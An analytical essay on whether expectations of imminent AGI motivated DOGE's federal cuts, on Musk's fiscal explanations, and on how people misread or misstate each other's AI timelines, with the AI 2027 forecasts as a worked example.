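Suppose an office costs $15 million a year and does work worth $20 million a year. If AI will take over the work in two years, closing the office today loses $10 million in total, so the government would do better to wait. If the work were worth only $10 million a year, the government should close the office today whether or not AI was coming. So the date AI takes over doesn't affect whether to close the office today, as long as the government can close it whenever it likes.

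When AI arrives matters if the chance to cut won't come again. Suppose the current president can close the office but his successors won't be able to. If AI arrives in two years, closing the office now loses the government $10 million before then, but afterwards saves the $15 million a year it would have spent on staff whose work AI could do. The government recovers its loss in eight months. If AI takes 20 years, the government loses $100 million first and needs almost seven more years to recover it.

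This is probably the best case for DOGE that a short timeline can provide. It depends on AI taking over government work soon after AGI exists, but adoption could take years. It also depends on the temporary damage being tolerable, and going two years without the people who maintain nuclear weapons could be much worse than losing $10 million. By late 2026, AI hadn't replaced the federal workforce, and even the AI Futures Project was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. Anyone who supported the cuts because they expected AGI by late 2026 had underestimated how long the government would have to manage without those employees.

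### Musk's explanation

Musk talked as if he had a short timeline. In June 2025, soon after he left Washington, he told an audience that digital superintelligence could arrive that year or the next, according to Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025). But when he explained the cuts, he didn't say that AI would replace the people he had fired.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison, Musk agreed that AI and Tesla's Optimus robots would bring double-digit economic growth within years. Patel then asked what the point of the DOGE cuts was if the economy was going to grow so much.

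Musk first said that waste and fraud "are not good things to have". He then said he had been worried about the debt, because interest payments had passed a trillion dollars a year and exceeded the military budget. He had hoped to "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" long enough for AI and robots to solve the problem. Without them, he said, the country was "1000%" certain to go bankrupt.

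Musk's position is coherent, since a person can think that AI will eventually pay off the debt and still want to cut spending if they fear a debt crisis will come first. He thought the government might run out of money before AI could help, whereas Farrell's contact thought AGI would make the loss of government staff harmless.

People who expect AGI soon can therefore favor cutting staff because AI will replace them, keeping staff until it does, or cutting spending to delay a debt crisis. Their preference depends on what they think of the staff's work, how easily the government can fire people later, and how close that crisis is.

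How much time could DOGE have bought? Suppose the government borrows $2 trillion a year, and AI will solve the debt problem after three years. If DOGE saves money from the start, the government will take longer to borrow the $6 trillion that it would otherwise have borrowed by then:

| Savings each year | Where the figure comes from | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Social Security fraud, from an inspector general's report that Patel cited | Less than a week |
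| $100–200 billion | Musk's estimate for requiring a spending code on every Treasury payment | Two to four months |
| $750 billion | Musk's guess that at least a tenth of federal spending is waste and fraud | Almost two years |

Musk's explanation makes much more sense if he believed the last figure. He reached it by arguing that a 90% efficient government would still waste $750 billion a year, and that the actual government was less efficient. Patel called this a strange way to estimate fraud. Musk also cited an official estimate of roughly $500 billion a year, but he admitted that even obvious fraud had been extremely difficult to cut. If DOGE could realistically save only $100 billion or so, it would have gained very little time by Musk's forecast.

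Bankruptcy within a few years is also doubtful. Fortune points out that the US borrows in its own currency and that the Federal Reserve can buy its bonds, which makes an outright default less likely. A crisis could take other forms, such as a sudden jump in interest rates, but nobody knows when one would happen.

Patel also asked why Musk hadn't gone after the tariffs and permit rules that slow the building of AI and robots. If only AI can solve the debt, speeding it up should help more than cancelling software licences. Musk answered, "I'm not the president." That is a fair answer, since his job was to find savings and he didn't control trade policy, but it also means the job was a poor way to pursue the goal he described.

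Musk had made a similar argument in November 2025. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the 'insanely high'* (Pringle, 2025) reports his guess that within three years output would grow faster than the money supply, that prices might then fall, and that interest rates would go to zero, making the debt a smaller problem. Fortune objects that falling prices would increase the real burden of the debt, because it is fixed in dollars.

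Both interviews took place months after Musk had left Washington, when he had an obvious reason to present a disappointing project as part of a larger plan. In another 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he described DOGE's findings as about 80% waste and 20% fraud. Musk could have cared about waste and also wanted to buy time for AI, but an explanation he gave before the cuts would be stronger evidence than one he gave a year later.

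Musk's quarrel with Trump is better evidence that he did care about the debt. Pringle reports that they fell out partly over the president's 2025 tax and spending bill, which Musk said undermined DOGE's work. The quarrel put at risk the government contracts that Musk's companies depend on. But an ordinary fiscal conservative would also have opposed the bill, and Musk had a commercial reason to dislike it, because it ended tax credits for electric car buyers.

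### Other reasons for the cuts

Many conservatives wanted a smaller federal government long before anyone expected AGI. Farrell himself says he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading the online manifestos that inspired some of DOGE's technologists. Vought had his own reasons for wanting cuts and would presumably still have wanted them if AI progress had stopped in 2024.

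Some of the technologists also had reasons for the cuts that didn't depend on AI. In *DOGE*, Moynihan describes how the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who portrays democracy as fundamentally broken, influenced people such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance. Someone who agrees with Yarvin might want to tear down federal agencies even if they expect AGI to take a century.

Others made a fiscal case for the cuts. In a talk at the Hoover Institution, the investor Joe Lonsdale, a friend of Musk, said the right cuts could bring enough growth to eliminate the deficit and start paying off the debt. He also wanted to stop hundreds of billions of dollars from going to non-profits run by activists, so his reasons were ideological as well as financial.

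DOGE could also be defended as an experiment in reform. In *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen said he hadn't seen anyone succeed in reforming the regulatory process in about 40 years of living near Washington. He wondered whether the best available option was to break a lot of things now and let the next administration put some of them back together. This argument depends on how long a broken agency takes to rebuild, not on any AI forecast.

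Private interest is harder to assess, because it can operate alongside any of these beliefs. Another of Farrell's readers pointed to the private-equity investors involved with DOGE and suggested that some people might sincerely expect AGI while others saw only a chance to make money. Musk had interests of his own, since his companies sell to the government, answer to its regulators and make AI that could do some of its work. Cybernetic Forests' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* suggests that leaders have a political motive for talking up AI, because they can present a contested decision as the result of machine analysis instead of winning the argument for it. They could do this without believing their own claims about AI.

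The cuts would probably have happened without a belief in imminent AGI, because there were so many other reasons for them. Vought and Lonsdale would still have wanted a smaller government if nobody in Washington had expected AGI before 2050, and it is hard to imagine the administration risking so much disruption because of AGI alone. The belief could more easily have affected how carelessly DOGE made the cuts, because people who think an agency will be obsolete in two years have less reason to worry about breaking it.

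### What would settle the question?

The pattern of the cuts offers some clues, because each motive should have led DOGE to different targets:

| Main motive | Likely targets |
|---|---|
| AGI will soon replace officials | Desk jobs closest to automation, with plans for AI to take over the work |
| Shrinking the government | Agencies that conservatives had opposed for years |
| Reducing the debt | The most expensive programmes, while sparing staff who bring in money |
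| Private profit | Regulators of the investors' own companies, or services those companies could sell |

The attack on USAID fits the second row best. Foreign aid had been a conservative target for decades, but the agency accounted for only around 1% of federal spending. The Internal Revenue Service cuts fit poorly with the goal of reducing the debt, since tax collectors bring in more than they cost. The government's rehiring of critical employees suggests that nobody had a plan for AI to do their jobs.

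But these clues are weak. Many of the first people fired were recent hires on probation, whom the government could dismiss most easily, so the pattern partly reflects employment law. Different people also chose different cuts. Statecraft's *50 Thoughts on DOGE* compares people trying to understand the project to blind men feeling different parts of an elephant.

Records from the time would be much more useful. If the people choosing the cuts wrote in early 2025 that an office could close because AI would do its work by 2027, that would be strong evidence for Farrell's claim. The evidence would be stronger still if they had spared similar offices whose work they didn't expect AI to do. If they discussed waste, ideology and legal obstacles in hundreds of messages but never mentioned future AI, the claim would look much weaker.

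Researchers could also ask DOGE's former staff when they had expected AGI and which cuts they had supported. If those who expected it by 2027 had wanted much deeper cuts than colleagues with similar politics who expected it later, their timelines probably influenced the cuts they supported. Their answers might be unreliable, though, since people may remember their old forecasts as more sensible than they were.

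### From DOGE's failure to slower AI

At the end of May 2025, a blogger who had been both curious and sceptical about DOGE reasoned in the opposite direction, from DOGE to AI. He called the project a disaster, and its failure led him to expect AI to change the economy more slowly. Prominent technology leaders seemed to expect AGI by 2030 at the latest, with AI deeply embedded in the economy by then. But he concluded from DOGE that technologists overlook human and organisational obstacles, and he now expected most institutions to resist AI successfully.

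He was revising his view of how AI would spread more than his view of its abilities. He still expected AI companies to automate almost all of their own research within five years, but thought it would be hard for such systems to spread through the rest of the economy. So his forecast for AGI itself might hardly have changed.

DOGE's failure is some evidence for slow diffusion, since even a team with the president's support and enthusiasm for AI couldn't easily change how agencies worked. But the blogger also concluded that there was less waste and corruption than he had thought, and that civil servants were more competent. If DOGE failed because there was little waste to cut, its failure isn't evidence of how quickly a hospital or a law firm will adopt useful AI. He acknowledged that he was relying on a single case.

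His inference also depends on what DOGE was trying to do. He mentions the objection that DOGE was always an ideological purge, and answers that some people who worked on it seem to have made a good-faith effort to improve efficiency. If the objection is right, DOGE's leaders weren't seriously trying to make the government more efficient, so their failure to do so provides little evidence about AI.

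## Why do people misread or misstate each other's timelines?

The dispute over DOGE was partly about what other people privately believed, as many arguments about AI policy eventually are. Motivated reasoning and motivated attribution can both distort these arguments. In motivated reasoning, people reach a belief partly because they want it to be true or find it useful, so a preferred policy can shape their own timeline. In motivated attribution, people ascribe a belief or motive to someone else because it helps their own side. The psychology experiments below bear on both, but none tested AI timelines, so they apply here only by analogy.

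### When a policy shapes a belief

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay asked Republicans and Democrats to read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some participants also read about a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. Only 22% of Republicans who read about the regulatory remedy believed that temperatures would rise by at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market remedy. The choice of remedy did not affect Democrats' beliefs about the temperature rise.

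In one experiment, people who favoured gun control played down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so Democrats weren't simply more objective. Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, so the 33-point gap among Republicans could be far from the true figure.

An investor who dislikes regulation might doubt short timelines because the people who talk about them often want licences and pauses. Someone who already wants a pause might find short timelines easy to believe. But the direction of the bias is hard to predict, because people disagree about what to do if AGI is near. A short timeline could be as useful to a defence official who wants tighter chip controls and more data centres as it is to a campaigner for a pause.

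Friends and colleagues can influence a timeline too. Eli Lifland gives an example in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a dated record of his and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts. In mid-2024 he moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he had been spending time with people with shorter timelines. He no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind; they may have given him good arguments, or he may just have drifted towards their view.

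Three years earlier, he had tried to correct for that kind of influence. He assumed that people who work on AI safety are biased towards short timelines, or join the field because they already hold them, so he kept his median at about 2060. By July 2022 he had concluded that he'd badly underestimated AI's progress on two well-known benchmarks, and he moved his median to 2050. Correcting for other people's bias may have made his own forecast worse.

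### Judging what other people believe

In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave American students essays about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to rate each writer's real view from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). They told some students that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the side had been assigned.

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
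|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Someone else assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If readers had fully allowed for the assignment, the gap should have almost disappeared, but half of it remained. Some of that may be reasonable, since a fluent defence of Castro could suggest sympathy for him. The experiment is still a reason for caution when inferring a timeline from a minister's speech or a company lobbyist's testimony, because employers largely decide what ministers and lobbyists say. The students had nothing to gain from misjudging the writers, so a commentator who misreads an opponent's timeline may be making the same honest mistake.

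Rivalry probably makes people misread each other more. For *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges surveyed 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. People on each side thought their own group was driven more by love of the group than by hatred of the other side, but thought the other side was driven more by hatred. The bias shrank when the researchers offered Americans money for accurate answers about the opposing party, so people can apparently judge their rivals more fairly when they have a reason to try.

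People also find it hard to see bias in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that Stanford students thought they were less prone to common biases than the average American. In another of their studies, students who had rated themselves better than their peers read a description of this tendency, and only about a quarter then accepted that it had affected their ratings. Pronin's later work suggests that people look for bias in their own thoughts, where they rarely find it, but judge other people's bias by their behavior. An AI safety researcher can therefore be sure that her own fears are sincere, while suspecting her opponent of bias because he used to work for an investment firm.

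### What each side accuses the others of

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to curb the power of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that AI companies claim AGI is near because the claim attracts investment, and that the claim also gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm existing systems do. AI companies do have a financial motive. OpenAI, for example, lost about $5 billion in 2024 and was then trying to raise $40 billion. AI Now also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

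That survey asked whether current methods would be enough, not when AGI would come, so a researcher who expected a new method within five years could have agreed with the majority. The companies also all have a motive to attract investors, yet their leaders give different dates. One of AI Now's own footnotes cites a March 2025 report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AI to match humans at any task in five to ten years. That month, Anthropic told the White House to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027.

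The safety organisation Redwood Research quotes that submission in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Its author doubted the forecast and knew of no other AI company with an official timeline. A company that only wanted to excite investors could have made a vaguer promise that nobody could later prove wrong. But a bold date attracts attention immediately, and any embarrassment would come later.

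Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to get rules that hurt their rivals. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Large companies can afford paperwork that would ruin a start-up. But this suspicion can be checked against the rules a company supports. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it would be a poor way to hurt start-ups.

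Critics accuse safety advocates of choosing frightening dates to win regulation. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI adviser, has referred to a "doomer industrial complex". The best evidence for this accusation is that some of the people with the shortest timelines openly campaign for delay. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen call for measures to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

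However, many safety advocates publicly lengthened their timelines in 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, and they generally still wanted stronger regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner thought many people should be working on the problem if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

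People who had picked their dates to win regulation would have had little reason to announce later ones. A critic could reply that if these people kept the same policy views when their forecasts changed, those views never depended on the forecasts. That seems largely right, and Russell would probably agree, but it undermines the accusation that they picked dates to win regulation, because someone whose case doesn't depend on a short timeline has less reason to invent one. Short timelines also don't reliably win regulation. Vance read *AI 2027*, but when an interviewer asked him about a pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

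In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes a more careful criticism of safety advocates. He argues that their warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival, but he describes the road there as "(mostly) paved with good intentions". Someone can accept his account of the effects without believing that anybody lied about when they expected AGI.

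Sceptics, in turn, are accused of denying that AGI is close so that they can protect chip sales or avoid regulation. The usual targets are Sacks and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, whose posts about AGI Kokotajlo called "deranged and/or dishonest". Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (The Next Web, *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*), and some people who expect AGI soon say that Sacks repeats the arguments of the chipmaker Nvidia. The argument for keeping chips from China is strongest if AGI is close, so anyone who wants to sell those chips has a reason to say it isn't.

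But Nvidia and its customers' investors also profit when people expect AI to become far more capable soon. The view that best suits them is that AI will be enormously profitable and not very dangerous, which someone can argue without denying AGI. Sceptics also had ordinary evidence for their doubts, since OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed a lot of users in August 2025 after many people had expected it to be a big step towards AGI. Before leaving the White House in mid-2026, Krishnan helped broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Platformer describes the administration as reconsidering its view of AI risk after a new frontier model appeared. Officials who changed their minds when the technology improved were probably not just protecting chip sales, though political pressure may also have influenced them.

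### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other people slow down in time. Lifland said in a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, episode *50*) that the group didn't think anyone had written a good scenario that played events all the way through.

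At publication, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024, but he changed it two months before publication. The authors considered moving the story back a year, but decided that the rewriting would take too long and wouldn't change the story's implications. They gave their later medians in a footnote on the front page.

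For Kokotajlo, 2027 was still the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving before 2027, 22% during 2027, 18% during 2028 and 48% later or never. Their most likely year is 2027 and their median falls in 2028, but they think there is a 78% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. (These numbers are invented.)

The two authors' medians have moved a long way in both directions:

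| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (for transformative AI) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts the year and a half by which Kokotajlo said both medians had moved.

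In November 2025, Kokotajlo posted that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030. The OpenAI employee Roon replied "bro what", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025).

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took the revision as a much larger concession. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, and that it was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". He thought the US had built its national policy around an idea nobody had ever grounded in sound analysis.

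Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so he could accept the words "probably not this decade". By that he would have meant that AGI had slightly less than an even chance of arriving by then, while Marcus thought the chance was far lower. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 left a 28% chance of AGI arriving during the current presidential term, so his revision couldn't support "never was". Marcus's arguments for that claim, such as the tendency of language models to invent facts and break the rules of chess, don't depend on what Kokotajlo thinks.

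Marcus had at least been consistent. When *AI 2027* came out, he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and gave events like those in the scenario "some very small probability". He also called such material "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. The scenario may have that effect, but marketing is a strange description of its purpose, since its writers wanted those companies to slow down.

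According to Marcus, the postponement left Krishnan angry that someone had sold him a "bill of goods". In posts that Obsolete and Transformer quote, Krishnan himself called imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and wrote in December 2025 that "timelines keep expanding".

The December remark was accurate about Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts since the spring, but it left out the earlier years, when Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Krishnan had a point if "imminent" meant within a few months, but "proven wrong" went too far, because nobody could show in 2025 that a forecast of 2028 or 2031 had failed.

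Four months after the December remark, Kokotajlo and Lifland began moving their forecasts earlier again, having seen new measurements from METR and results for newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They had been assuming that the length of software task AI could complete doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut that to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. The shift to earlier dates in 2026 doesn't prove *AI 2027* right, just as the shift to later dates in 2025 didn't refute it, because a revised forecast only shows how the forecaster now reads the evidence.

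The group also grades its own scenario. In April 2026 it estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and by August its estimate was 70–90%. Its members chose the measures and have reputations to protect, so outsiders should check those figures. But they also admit misses, conceding for example that China doesn't seem to have brought its AI projects together by mid-2026, as it had in the scenario.

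News articles have also misstated timelines. The AI Futures Project complained about articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, some of which compared the mode of Kokotajlo's old forecast with the median of his new one. By that comparison, his forecast slipped by about three and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but his median slipped by only about two and a half. Some articles also attributed dates from the group's online model to Kokotajlo when the model was using Lifland's settings.

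The group accepts some of the blame, since it hadn't reported its medians very prominently, and it later changed the model's default settings. One of the articles may have been fairer than the complaint suggests. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has almost the same headline as the Guardian's, said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and that some of the group had longer timelines.

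The authors were open about their forecasts, but they put a year in the title and their doubts about it in a footnote. That made a misunderstanding likely and probably helped the scenario spread. One author has said that the title wasn't their own first choice and that the group used a survey to help pick it.

### When an interest counts as evidence

Everyone in these disputes has a stake in the answer. OpenAI needs investors, Kokotajlo wants a slowdown, and Marcus has built much of his reputation on the limits of language models. A speaker's stake makes a statement less informative, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

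Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive privately expects AGI within five years, and the executive then announces that he does. He would be 90% likely to say so if he believed it, and 80% likely if he didn't, because the announcement helps him raise money. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, so the observer should raise her estimate to only about 33%. If the same announcement came from a retired researcher with no financial stake, who would be only 10% likely to make it without believing it, her estimate should rise from 30% to 79%.

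The executive's interest makes his announcement almost worthless as evidence, but it gives the observer no reason to lower their estimate below 30%. People make this mistake when they hear a self-interested claim and conclude that the opposite must be true. The announcement would justify a lower estimate only if he were less likely to make it when he believed it than when he didn't.

All this concerns what the executive believes, not when AGI will arrive. His forecast could come true even if he exaggerated his confidence in it, or fail even if he sincerely believed it. Disputing the date itself requires evidence about AI, such as test results or the number of firms using it.

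A speaker's conflict of interest matters most when listeners can't check the claim. If an AI company says that an unreleased model did very well in private tests, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's honesty. Platformer's columnist tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. They might reasonably take that into account when he judges the White House's AI policy, but it is no reason to doubt his quotations from Vance's speech, which they can look up.

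Critics who attribute an executive's timeline to self-interest also need to work out beforehand which dates those interests would favor. Some accuse the heads of AI companies of giving early dates to please investors, and others accuse them of giving late dates to put off regulation. If an executive's interests would explain either answer equally well, they are not evidence against the answer he gave.

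### How to attribute a timeline fairly

The best way to establish someone's timeline is to start with what they said about the date and when they said it. Kokotajlo's statements in April 2025 show that he wasn't certain of 2027. Krishnan's posts show that he didn't think AGI was imminent, but they give no date, so it would be unfair to say he thought AGI would never come.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. When Kokotajlo announced in November 2025 that his timelines had lengthened, he gave his opponents an argument, so he very probably meant it. OpenAI's Sam Altman is a less clear case. Asked whether investors were overhyping AI, he said yes and predicted that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money". Although Altman himself raises money from investors, his statement might have hurt his rivals' fundraising more than his own, and it concerned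 investment, not the date of AGI.

A person's past forecasts can also help show whether they mean the date they give, though an honest forecaster will change the date as evidence arrives. Kokotajlo's median was already 2029 in 2021, years before he had a scenario to promote. In February 2024 he said he expected to need his money within about three years, because that was when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. Changes that follow fashion are less reassuring. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a podcast, says short timelines were popular in early 2025, fell out of favour later that year and returned in early 2026. Forecasters who moved each time might have been following the evidence or each other, so it matters whether they gave reasons. Telling investors "five years" and regulators "several decades" in the same month would be much more suspicious.

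Checking whether the person accepts the description can also help. After Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, some readers cited it as proof that AI would never do much. The two replied that "normal" didn't mean trivial. They later wrote that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, and that things "would not be normal at all" if strong AGI arrived and spread within a decade. In the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, a demanding version of this check, a critic passes by stating an opponent's view so well that listeners can't tell the critic doesn't hold it.

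People are better at judging whether someone has described their beliefs correctly than at judging their own motives. If Marcus says that he doesn't think AGI is impossible, and that even 10 or 20 years is not long to prepare, that should settle what he claims to believe. But if an executive denies that money has influenced his timeline, his denial is weak evidence, because most of Pronin's students were just as sure that bias hadn't affected them. A critic would do better to find a case where the executive's forecast and his financial interest favored different choices, and see which one he followed.
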